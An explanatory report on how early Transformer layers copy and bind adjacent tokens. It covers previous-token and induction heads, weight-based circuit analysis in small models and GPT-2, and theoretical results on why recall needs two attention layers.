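# How early Transformer layers copy and bind adjacent tokens

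## Tokens, attention heads and two kinds of copying

A Transformer language model reads text as a sequence of short units called tokens and predicts, after each one, which token comes next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it now underlies most AI assistants. In the first layers, some components copy information about the preceding token into the current position. The vector at that position then represents a pair of tokens, and after further copying it can represent a whole word. Copying earlier tokens into a later position in this way is called token binding. A model depends on it to continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text, and to treat a word split into several tokens as one unit. Most of the evidence indicates that the copying happens in the early layers, but how strictly it is limited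 to them, and why, is less settled.

### From text to vectors

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before the network processes it. Byte-pair encoding is the de facto standard method for large language models, according to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026). *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it from a data-compression algorithm. The method starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats the counting and merging for as many rounds as the designer chooses. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. In a toy example from the 2015 paper, a tokenizer trained on "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" learns one symbol for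 "low" and another for a final "er", so it splits the unseen word "lower" into those two.

The merges follow frequency rather than meaning, so words can be split in odd places, and the same word can be split differently depending on context. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that " Ralph" with a leading space may be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph".

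The network replaces each token with a learned vector, its embedding. That vector is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Leaving out a normalization step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the layer as two additions:

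$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The vector at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have written. Many people call these vectors embeddings at every depth. Elhage and colleagues avoid the word, partly because they believe that some of the stream often holds information about tokens other than the present one, which is effectively token binding. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In the large models they examined, the token embeddings mostly occupied a small fraction of these dimensions, which leaves room for information about other tokens. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

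The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It does this separately at each position, using the same weights, so it can transform the information a position already holds, but only attention can bring in information from a neighbour.

### What an attention head computes

Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. The original Transformer had eight per layer. A head at position $i$ compares that position with each candidate position $j$, using vectors that it computes from the residual stream $x$ with three learned matrices:

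$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query $q_i$ encodes what the current position is to match against. The key $k_j$ encodes what there is at position $j$ to match. The value $v_j$ is the content that moves if the head attends to $j$. The match score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one:

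$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The exponentials amplify differences between scores. Three positions with scores of 4, 0 and 0 receive about 96, 2 and 2 per cent of the weight, so a moderately higher score is enough for a head to attend almost entirely to one position.

Elhage and colleagues regroup the four matrices into two products. $W_Q^T W_K$, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, determines what it moves from there. Because the two are separate, a picture of a head attending to the previous position shows where the information comes from but not what the head does with it.

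Both sums above stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues implemented it by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them zero weight. Without the mask, a model in training could read the next token from the text instead of predicting it. The mask also fixes the direction of token binding. The vector at the first piece of a split word does not depend on the pieces that follow, and the last piece is the earliest position where one vector can represent the whole word.

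If queries and keys depended on token identity alone, a given token would get the same score one step back as a hundred steps back. Models therefore usually get some explicit signal of order:

- Sinusoidal encoding, from the original Transformer, adds to each embedding a fixed pattern of sines and cosines of the position number.
- Learned absolute encoding adds a trained vector for each position; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GPT-2 and BERT among its users.
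- Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that position affects their dot product only through the distance between them.
- ALiBi subtracts from each attention score a penalty proportional to distance.
- NoPE means no position encoding at all.

Models add sinusoidal and learned position vectors to the token embeddings, so later components can read them from the residual stream. RoPE and ALiBi instead encode position in the attention scores and add no position vector to the stream. RoPE is now the default, according to *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026), but some models use other schemes. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) lists ALiBi in BLOOM and Falcon, and a NoPE scheme in Kimi K3, where an attention variant called KDA supplies order implicitly. The theory of depth and position addresses how a head uses these signals to find the previous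 position.

### Where the two kinds of copying occur

Researchers use the word "copying" for two operations whose results go to different places.

A previous-token head attends mainly to the position just before the current one and writes the identity of that preceding token into the current position's vector. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes the added vector as "[A] is previous", where A is the preceding token. This vector need not change the next-token prediction directly, but it becomes useful when a later layer reads it.

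Given a text of the form A B … A, an induction head attends from the second A to B and copies B to the output, making the model more likely to produce B next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define such heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary text does not help. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) divides this behaviour into prefix matching, which finds the earlier occurrence, and copying, which raises the probability of the token that followed it.

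A repeated name that is split into several tokens shows both operations. The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* examines a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs, whose tokenizer splits " Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley". The example text is the opening of the first Harry Potter book, which mentions "Mr. Dursley" near the start and breaks off a few lines later at "Mrs. Durs". The correct next token is "ley".

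The work starts at the first "ley", long before the model needs the answer. There a previous-token head in the first layer attends one step back and adds the identity of "urs". If it puts all its weight on that step, and if one ignores normalization, position and the other heads, the vector becomes

$$x_{\text{ley}} = e_{\text{ley}} + W_O W_V\, e_{\text{urs}}$$

where $e$ is a token's embedding. The formula isn't symmetric. The neighbour's embedding passes through the head's matrices and the token's own does not, so "urs" followed by "ley" gives a different vector from "ley" followed by "urs". And because a head writes to only a small part of the stream (often 64 or 128 dimensions' worth), it can put the neighbour where it hardly disturbs the token's own embedding. A later layer can then read either one.

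In the second layer, an induction head at the second "urs" forms its query from that token. The key at the first "ley" now contains the information that "urs" came before it, so the query matches the key and the head attends to that position. The head's OV circuit then copies the identity of "ley", which raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

Without the copy in the first layer, the keys would reflect only each token's own identity. The query from the second "urs" would match the first "urs", and the head would copy "urs" again instead of the token after it, "ley". The causal mask prevents the first "urs" from receiving information about "ley", but it allows "ley" to receive information about the "urs" before it. Token binding stores this information at "ley", so the minimal induction mechanism needs one head to bind the tokens and another, in a later layer, to match the query to "ley"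 and copy it.

This account is too simple for the model in question. When the post's experiments kept only the pathways just described, they restored 35 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the induction heads provide. For one thing, the account leaves out longer matches. In the example, " D" matches as well as "urs", and the heads use that. Saanum (2025) also concludes that induction heads are more sophisticated than the simple account, with computations that depend on context.

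After a single step of copying, the vector at "ley" reflects "urs" but not " D". To combine all three parts of the name at "ley", either a head must attend two positions back or a later layer must copy what "urs" already received from " D". Combining the parts of a split word is one case of what *From Tokens to Words* (2024) calls detokenization, the process by which early layers combine local context and turn raw tokens into representations of concepts or entities.

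Once the last token of a word represents the whole word, attention heads can copy whole words to the output as well as single tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words. Their example is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane". When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat the word, its token induction heads attend to "window", the next token to copy. Its concept induction heads attend to "ane", the end of the word, where information about the whole word is more likely to be. Binding therefore seems to supply the key that determines where a token induction head attends, and the content that a concept induction head copies.

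In work on language models, "binding" can also mean linking an attribute to its entity. In "Ann brought the soup and Tim brought the bread", a model has to link the bread to Tim. An attribute and its entity may be many tokens apart. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) studies the closely related problem of how models retrieve items stated earlier in the context. It reports that models with RoPE in every layer relied most on position, while those that vary the encoding between layers relied more on other mechanisms. These results don't settle the separate question of how a token's vector comes to include its neighbour.

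### Counting layers

This report numbers layers from zero, so Layer 0 is the first block and Layer 1 the second. In the Dursley example, the previous-token head is in Layer 0 and the induction heads are in Layer 1. The post labels them 0.0, 1.5 and 1.6, with the layer before the dot and the head after it. Usage varies between and within papers. Barez and colleagues number layers from one. Elhage and colleagues count from zero when they label an induction head 1:8, but elsewhere in the same article they refer to that model's two layers as layer 1 and layer 2.

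A second off-by-one error comes from not saying whether a vector was read before or after a layer. Busigin and Pinter (2026) explain in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* that the residual stream entering Layer 0 is only the token embedding, while the stream leaving Layer 0 already includes what one complete block has added. Information about a neighbour can therefore be present in the output of Layer 0, which is also the input of Layer 1.

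"Shallow" is also ambiguous, because models differ so much in depth. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, Llama-2-7b has 32 and GPT-3 has 96. Busigin and Pinter found detokenization concentrated in the first 6 to 30 per cent of layers across twelve models. Thirty per cent is fewer than four layers in GPT-2 small but almost 29 in GPT-3, which few people would call shallow. Unless a percentage is given, "shallow" means the first few layers of a model, whatever its total depth. In the two-layer models, Layer 0 is half the network, and a previous-token head that feeds an induction head can only be there. Finding it there shows how the mechanism can work, but it is not evidence that a deeper model would keep the copying in its early layers.

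## What the weights show

In a two-layer model without MLPs, a researcher can find the copying circuit from the parameters alone. This works because, apart from normalization and the softmax inside each head, the model only multiplies vectors by fixed matrices and adds the results, and the researcher can multiply those matrices together in advance.

### Tables of tokens

The model also has an embedding matrix $W_E$, which holds the token embeddings, and an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues begin with a model that has no layers between the two, so it computes $W_U W_E$, a table with one row and one column per token. Because no information moves between positions, the table can at best approximate how often one token follows another, so "Obama" gets a high score after "Barack".

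Adding one attention layer adds one term per head:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j$$

Here $t_i$ is a vector with a one in the entry for the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The product after $A^h_{ij}$ extends the head's OV circuit to whole tokens. Each column shows how attending to a particular token changes the score of every possible next token. The matching table for the QK circuit, $W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E$, shows how strongly each token attends to each other token when position is left out. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, which is too many to read in full, but it is possible to look up a particular pair or search for the largest values.

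Together, the two tables give what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. In "keep … in mind", the head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the score of "mind". One table links "in" to "keep" and the other links "keep" to "mind", but neither links "in" to "mind". A head that raises the scores of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" therefore also raises those of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Such errors were common in the tables.

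Some heads in one-layer models can complete words that have been split into fragments. At the fragment "R", they attend back to an earlier, unsplit " Ralph" and raise the score of "alph". They can do this because the weights store an association between " Ralph" and its fragments. No vector in the model represents the pair "R", "alph", so the process is only a little like detokenization. It doesn't work for a name that the weights don't already associate with its pieces, and a one-layer model has no earlier layer to bind the tokens.

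### A test for copying

To find copying without reading billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of each head's token-to-token OV table $M$. An eigenvalue is a number $\lambda$ for which some combination of tokens $v$ satisfies $Mv = \lambda v$. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises the scores of the same tokens. In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues should be about equally common, and many should be complex numbers. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copied significantly, and inspecting the tables supported this result.

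Elhage and colleagues admit that the test isn't proof. A table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some token's own score. For a vocabulary of two tokens, take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Positive eigenvalues in the matrix that maps an attended token to output scores guarantee copying only on average across tokens. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal, whose entries show how much attending to each token raises that token's own score. For example, a matrix for two tokens can have eigenvalues 1 and 2 even though attending to the first token lowers that token's score by 1 and raises the other token's by 2.

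The test has a bigger gap for token binding. Because $M$ extends to the output scores, the test finds heads that copy a token into the prediction. A previous-token head can write the previous token's identity into dimensions that the unembedding hardly reads, so it could work perfectly and still look unremarkable on this test. Detecting such a head requires checking what a later layer reads.

### How two heads make an induction circuit

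A later head can use an earlier head's output in its queries, its keys or its values. Induction depends on the keys, and Elhage and colleagues call this case K-composition. Write $W_{QK}$ for $W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_{OV}$ for $W_O W_V$, and suppose that a head $p$ in Layer 0 attends exactly one step back. As with "urs" and "ley", the vector at position $j$ is then $e_j + W_{OV}^p\, e_{j-1}$. Leaving the query as the plain embedding $e_i$, the score that a Layer 1 head gives to position $j$ is

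$$e_i^T W_{QK}\,\big(e_j + W_{OV}^p\, e_{j-1}\big) = e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j \;+\; e_i^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^p\, e_{j-1}$$

The last term compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$. If the matrix $W_{QK} W_{OV}^p$ gives a high score whenever the two match, the head attends to whatever followed the current token earlier in the text.

Some numbers make this concrete. Take the text A B C D E F A, and give the residual stream twelve dimensions: six to mark the current token and six to mark its predecessor. The embeddings use the first six. The previous-token head looks one step back and copies what it finds there into the last six. The Layer 1 head compares the first six dimensions of the query with the last six of each key and gives a score of 5 for a match and 0 otherwise. (The first A has no predecessor, so the example leaves its second slot empty. Trained models often have a start-of-text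 token in front.)

| Position | Current token | Preceding token | Score from the final A | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | none | 0 | 0.006 |
| 1 | B | A | 5 | 0.961 |
| 2 | C | B | 0 | 0.006 |
| 3 | D | C | 0 | 0.006 |
| 4 | E | D | 0 | 0.006 |
| 5 | F | E | 0 | 0.006 |
| 6 | A | F | 0 | 0.006 |

The position of B receives $e^5/(e^5+6)$, or about 96%, of the attention. The OV circuit then reads the first six dimensions at that position, which encode B, and raises B's score.

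The separate slots are essential. If the previous-token head wrote the neighbour into the same six dimensions as the current token, the query for A would match the first A, the B that follows it and the final A itself equally, and each would get about a third of the attention. Longer text also requires a higher score. With one match among 1,000 positions, a score of 5 gives the match only 13 per cent of the attention, and the head needs a score of about 10 to get back to 96 per cent.

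The slots are less tidy in a trained model, but one can still test for the same structure. For each induction head in a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues applied their eigenvalue test to the OV table and to the matching matrix that K-composition creates. Every induction head scored at the extreme positive end on both. These results add to the evidence from strong K-composition, which is how they first noticed the heads, because strong composition could also have produced negative or mixed eigenvalues and implies nothing about the OV tables.

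They measured the strength of composition with a score that later work took over:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_1 \rVert_F}$$

$W_1$ is the earlier head's OV matrix and, for K-composition, $W_2$ is the later head's QK matrix. The norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If the later head reads the dimensions that the earlier one writes, the product's norm is large relative to the norms of its factors. The published diagram of these scores contained an error because the software had reordered the matrices to save time, which preserves eigenvalues but not this norm. The original diagram showed only one Layer 0 head feeding the induction heads. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even in a two-layer toy model, the circuit uses more than the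 immediately preceding token.

In composition through values, a later head copies what an earlier head has moved, and the two behave like one "virtual" head whose attention pattern is the product of both patterns. Two previous-token heads in a row thus bring in information from two positions back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one position back but not heads that attend two positions back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already supply the information from two positions back. In their two-layer model, however, removing all the virtual heads made little difference to the predictions.

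### Does the circuit account for the behaviour?

The AI safety organization Redwood Research tested this circuit in two-layer attention-only models. Its researchers replaced a head's attention scores with an idealized version and compared the resulting change in loss, the measure of prediction error, with the change from removing the head. The idealized previous-token head always attended exactly one token back. This version recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference, so this description of the head is nearly complete.

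The induction head was more complicated. A rule that attended to the first token and to exact A B … A matches recovered about 65 per cent. Adding longer matches, in which A B C earlier in the text lets a later A B predict C, recovered another 10 points, leaving about a quarter unexplained. Redwood also found that the head's OV circuit copies some semantically similar tokens as well as exact ones. The separate slots were visible in the weights. The previous-token head's OV matrix moves the previous token's identity into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix maps it back to the usual token embedding.

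These percentages are much higher than the 35 per cent from the Dursley experiments, but the tests differ. Replacing an attention pattern leaves the head's other inputs intact, while *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* also restricted the pathways that could supply those inputs.

### Position and content in GPT-2's first layer

GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, and its MLPs put nonlinear steps between one attention layer and the next. Multiplying everything out is no longer possible. Layer 0 is an exception, because its attention heads receive only a token embedding $e$ plus a learned position vector $p$. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, used this to split every attention score in the layer into six terms:

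$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j + p_i W p_j + p_i W e_j + e_i W p_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, e_j + b\, p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

$W$ is the head's QK matrix, $b$ comes from a constant that GPT-2 adds to its queries, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the vector's entries, which the normalization step divides by. The rest of the normalization folds into $W$ and $b$. The split is exact, so we can separate how much of a score comes from the tokens' identities and how much from their positions.

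The preference for nearby tokens comes from the two terms that contain only positions. Over most of the context, $b\,p_j$ rises steadily with $j$, so the most recent tokens the causal mask allows have the highest values. This resembles ALiBi, except that GPT-2 learned it. The other term, $p_i W p_j$, rises and falls in waves but is also high near the current position. After the softmax, the waves almost vanish and a strong preference for nearby tokens remains.

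To study content, Kamoda and colleagues took the second piece of a split word and used the weights alone, with no input text, to compute $e_i W e_j$ between it and each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. For "iens", head 0.7 ranks " sap" first and "Al" second, which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "yo" it ranks "Tok" first. Head 0.4 pairs "tarian" with "Liber". The preferences extend to phrases, pairing " Einstein" with " Albert", and " chloride" with " aluminum", " copper" and " vinyl".

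They then used AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one, to measure how well each head's scores distinguish the tokens that actually precede a given token in a large body of web text. Head 0.7 averaged 0.88, while heads 0.1 and 0.5 did worse than chance, at 0.40 and 0.29. A map of head 0.1's scores shows a clear diagonal, which means that scores are higher between copies of the same token, such as two occurrences of "iens".

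A high AUROC doesn't make a head useful for binding if the head spreads its attention over the whole page. Its positional kernel shows how far it looks. This is the attention pattern that the head would produce if every token in the text were identical. With $\text{pos}_{ij}$ for the kernel and $c_{ij}$ for the effect of content, and treating $\sigma$ as roughly constant, the attention weight becomes

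$$A_{ij} = \frac{\text{pos}_{ij}\, c_{ij}}{\sum_{m \le i} \text{pos}_{im}\, c_{im}}$$

The Layer 0 kernels have three shapes: a sharp decay over about five tokens, a slow decay over about fifty, and a nearly flat line. Kernel and content together sort the heads into the groups below, shown with the AUROC values from Kamoda and colleagues.

| Group | Heads in Layer 0 | AUROC, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
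| Local | 3, 4, 7 | 0.63, 0.69, 0.88 |
| Broad context | 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 0.73, 0.55, 0.79, 0.44, 0.40, 0.62 |
| Duplicate tokens | 1, 5 | 0.40, 0.29 |
| Role unclear | 11 | 0.81 |

Only head 0.7 is both local and very good at picking likely predecessors. Heads 0.11 and 0.6 rank predecessors well but attend far too broadly to attach one neighbour to the current token. The other local heads, 0.3 and 0.4, are only moderately selective. So the clearest evidence for detokenization in this layer's weights comes from one head, with partial support from two more.

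The broad-context heads also bring earlier tokens into the current vector, but this hardly counts as token binding. Their combined output is roughly a weighted average over the last fifty tokens. It loses their exact order, so it can't distinguish "urs" followed by "ley" from "ley" followed by "urs". The average is still enough to recognize a topic or a style. One neuron in the Layer 0 MLP uses it to distinguish Commonwealth English from American English.

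In GPT-2 small, local kernels are most common in Layers 2 to 4, not in Layer 0. Layer 1 tends towards slow decay and flat patterns. The kernels for these later layers are only estimates, because they are based on average keys from about 500 text samples and assume that position contributes the same thing in every text. That assumption is less safe in deeper layers.

### Composition between heads 4.11 and 5.5

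The best-known previous-token head in GPT-2 small is 4.11, in the fifth of twelve blocks. Researchers identified it by running the model on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next token should be "Mary". In the circuit they found, 4.11 feeds the induction head 5.5. Can that link be found from the weights?

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that head pairs with a known connection in GPT-2 small did not reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs. They then split each matrix into 64 components, each of which reads one direction in the residual stream and writes one direction, and scored the components separately. This made connections through queries and values easier to detect. For instance, one component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for its connection to a head that copies names.

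No component stood out in the key connection from 4.11 to 5.5, but that doesn't show that the connection is weak. The signals that Merullo and colleagues isolated are simple ones, such as "this token is a repeat" or "avoid the first name", and one or two directions can hold them. A previous-token head probably needs many directions at once to pass an induction head the identity of the previous token, which could be any of 50,257, so no single direction should dominate. If so, a method that looks for signals in one or two directions will miss token binding.

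*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) tests a measure better suited to a wide channel. Each GPT-2 head writes into a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream and reads its keys from another. The projection kernel (unrelated to the positional kernel) measures how much two such subspaces overlap, regardless of how strongly the weights use each direction. A score of 64 means the subspaces coincide, and random subspaces of this size score about 5.3 on average. In a two-layer attention-only model, the score was large for exactly two connections through keys, both from previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for only one of these, and it was also relatively high for many unrelated pairs. In GPT-2 small, the previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 had high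 overlap with the keys of induction heads.

The output of head 4.7 overlaps with the keys of many later heads, but the head attends mainly to its own position and so brings in little from its neighbours. A large overlap shows that one head writes to a subspace that another reads from. One also has to know the head's attention pattern to tell what it writes there.

Induction heads that read from such a channel can still match differently. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared head 5.5 with head 5.1 in the same layer. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activity as a small number of active features, and the weights then show which head contributes most to each feature. The top features for 5.1 respond when at least two preceding tokens match, while 5.5 mostly matches shorter stretches. This fits the extra 10 per cent that Redwood gained from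 longer matches. It also suggests why a model would keep several induction heads that look redundant.

### Where reading weights stops

A head's weights determine how it responds to an input, but not which inputs it receives or how much its response matters. Kamoda and colleagues encountered this limit in Layer 0. Based on its position terms alone, head 0.1 should favour nearby tokens, but on real web text it mostly attends to the current token. This is because its preference for identical tokens, with scores that reach 127, outweighs position terms that vary by about 40. Head 0.7 did behave on text as its position terms predicted. They also note that a detokenizing head should be less active when the current token is already a complete word, but they did not find where the weights might implement this.

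The softmax adds another difficulty, because the share of attention that one position gets depends on every other position in the text. A strong affinity between "iens" and " sap" produces little attention if another token has a much stronger one. The composition score and the projection kernel also ignore the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard Transformer's parameters. In GPT-2, four MLPs have already changed the stream before head 4.11 reads it.

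Newer methods split the weights into smaller pieces than heads, and their results suggest that the head may be the wrong unit of analysis. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter on any one input. They found previous-token behaviour spread over several heads, which use non-overlapping subspaces in their OV circuits. A search for a single previous-token head could therefore miss part of this behaviour. The method has to run the model on text to decide which pieces matter, so it does not rely on the weights alone.

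*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposed head 4.11. Editing the components that are active on few tokens changed the head's attention from "went" back to "John" more than editing the others did, which suggests the head partly responds to a token that follows a name. The rule "attend one step back" may therefore miss some sensitivity to content, even in the standard example of a previous-token head.

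GPT-2 can also perform induction without binding adjacent tokens. Because it adds position vectors to the residual stream, one head can attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy its position, and a later head can use that position to attend to the token after it. Elhage and colleagues call such methods pointer arithmetic. A model's weights may support both methods, in which case only patching or removing components while the model runs on text can show which one its predictions depend on.

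## What theory says about depth and position

A model normally needs two attention layers to recall what followed an earlier token, whether it binds tokens or uses pointers. A model that binds tokens needs two because, in a text of the form A B … A, the first A cannot attend to the B after it. B's position must therefore receive information about A before a later layer can match on it, as with "urs" and "ley".

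Extra layers don't open a route through the first A. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, multiply the attention patterns of two successive heads to see how information can travel. If A is at position $i$ and B at $i+1$, the combined attention from a later position $j$ to B is

$$(A^{h_2}A^{h_1})_{j,\,i+1} = \sum_{k=i+1}^{j} A^{h_2}_{j,k}\,A^{h_1}_{k,\,i+1}$$

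The sum starts at $i+1$, so information about B never passes through the first A. B's position has to store the identity of A even if A doesn't help predict what follows B, and the stored copy takes up room in the residual stream.

### The cost of recall in one layer

The causal mask determines where the model stores the pair, but it isn't the reason that one layer falls short. Without a mask, the first A could take in the B after it, and that would still be a round of copying before the match. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove a limit that holds with or without the mask. Their task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. Take a one-layer Transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision.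 If it solves the task for every sequence of length $n$, even over an alphabet of three symbols, then

$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. The result holds for any position encoding. Queries, keys and values can be arbitrary functions of a token and its position, and so can the step after attention, so a larger MLP doesn't help. The main restriction is on precision: rounding the outputs of the embedding functions and heads to $p$ bits must not change the model's answers.

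The proof turns the model into a way of sending messages. Alice holds $k$ bits and Bob holds an index. Bob must name the bit at that index after a single message from Alice. Alice doesn't know the index, so she has to send at least $k$ bits.

Now they write a sequence together. Alice's bits go in every second place. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and zeros before the others, and a final question mark ends the sequence. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third, they get

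$$0\;\;1\;\;0\;\;0\;\;?\;\;1\;\;0\;\;1\;\;?$$

The correct output is the token after the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob needs. In a one-layer model, each token's contribution to a head's output depends only on that token, its position and the final question mark, apart from the softmax's shared denominator. Alice can therefore add up her tokens' contributions without knowing the index. She sends Bob a weighted average of their values and the logarithm of their total weight, and he combines these with his own tokens to compute the model's answer. Her message takes on the order of $hmp$ bits and must be at least $k$ bits long, which is about half of $n$.

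This argument fails for two layers because of token binding. Once an earlier layer has copied each token into the next position, the vectors at Alice's positions depend on Bob's symbols, so she can no longer add them up alone. Sanford and colleagues point out that two layers can solve the task with a constant number of heads and dimensions and about $\log n$ bits of precision. A single layer must be exponentially larger to solve the same task.

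A single layer can still do the task if it is large enough, so *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) restricts the claim to one-layer models whose size stays fixed or grows more slowly than the text. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a layer for a closely related task. The input lists pairs of keys and values and then repeats one key, and the model must return its value. If keys and values occupy consecutive positions and the vocabulary has $N$ tokens, one layer needs a size of at least $\tfrac{1}{3} N \log N$. The paper's one-layer model comes within a constant factor of this bound. Its single head writes the whole input into one vector, with a separate dimension for each position, and the MLP looks up the answer in it. The vector needs $2N+2$ dimensions, or more than 100,000 for GPT-2's vocabulary.

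If each key already shares a position with its value, a single head and four dimensions are enough. Two layers with seven dimensions can handle keys and values at consecutive positions, because the first layer copies each key to the position of its value. Both constructions use idealized attention that puts all its weight on the highest score.

Hampe and colleagues also trained one-layer models on dictionaries of 100 pairs. Models with 16 or 32 dimensions exceeded 99 per cent accuracy when each key shared a position with its value, but stayed below 1 per cent when the two were in consecutive positions. Even with ten pairs and a vocabulary of 20, accuracy on consecutive positions reached only 22 per cent. The size bound can't explain this last result, because for $N = 20$ it is about 29, which one head with 32 dimensions exceeds at a single bit of precision. Their construction would need 42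 dimensions, so there may be no solution at 32, or there may be one that training doesn't find.

The bound is loose for real models too. The 12 heads in each layer of GPT-2 small move 64 numbers each, or about 12,000 bits per layer at 16-bit precision. The longest version of Alice and Bob's game that fits in its 1,024-token context needs only 511 bits, so the theorem does not rule out one-layer recall at GPT-2 small's width. It shows that a single layer must move more bits to do recall as texts grow, while two layers need few.

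Theorists have proved very little about deeper models. In *Every Bit Counts*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) write that current techniques seem far from showing that two layers cannot compute some key function. The only unconditional lower bound they know of for several layers applies to decoder-only models, which use a causal mask. None of these results gives a reason to expect copying in Layer 0 rather than Layer 20.

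### Two layers with one head each

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, construct a two-layer model for recall with one head per layer and no MLPs. If $x_s$ is the vector for the token at position $s$, the first layer produces the pair

$$z_s = [\,x_{s-1},\; x_s\,]$$

and the residual stream is twice as wide as a token vector so that both halves fit. The first head's query and key matrices are zero, so the content of the tokens has no effect on where it attends. It relies on an ALiBi-style penalty of $p$ per step, together with a mask that hides the current position as well as later ones. The previous token is then the nearest one available, and in a long text its share of the attention is

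$$\frac{1}{\sum_{r \ge 1} e^{-p(r-1)}} = 1 - e^{-p}$$

With $p = 5$, this is 99.3 per cent. The second head matches and copies like an induction head and needs no information about position. The whole construction's error is at most a constant times $e^{-p}$, however long the text is.

This model gives equal weight to every earlier occurrence of the current token, while the task of Sanford and colleagues counts only the latest. Wang and colleagues also extend the model to match several tokens at once. Two layers are still enough, but the first needs more heads, which together reach back over the required distances, and the residual stream must be wider. In principle, then, a model could gather all the pieces of a long word in a single layer. If a trained model instead passes them along over several layers, the reason must be its limited heads and width or how it learned.

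### How a head finds the previous position

Real models don't mask the current position, so a head needs another way to give the previous token more weight. The available methods depend on the position encoding.

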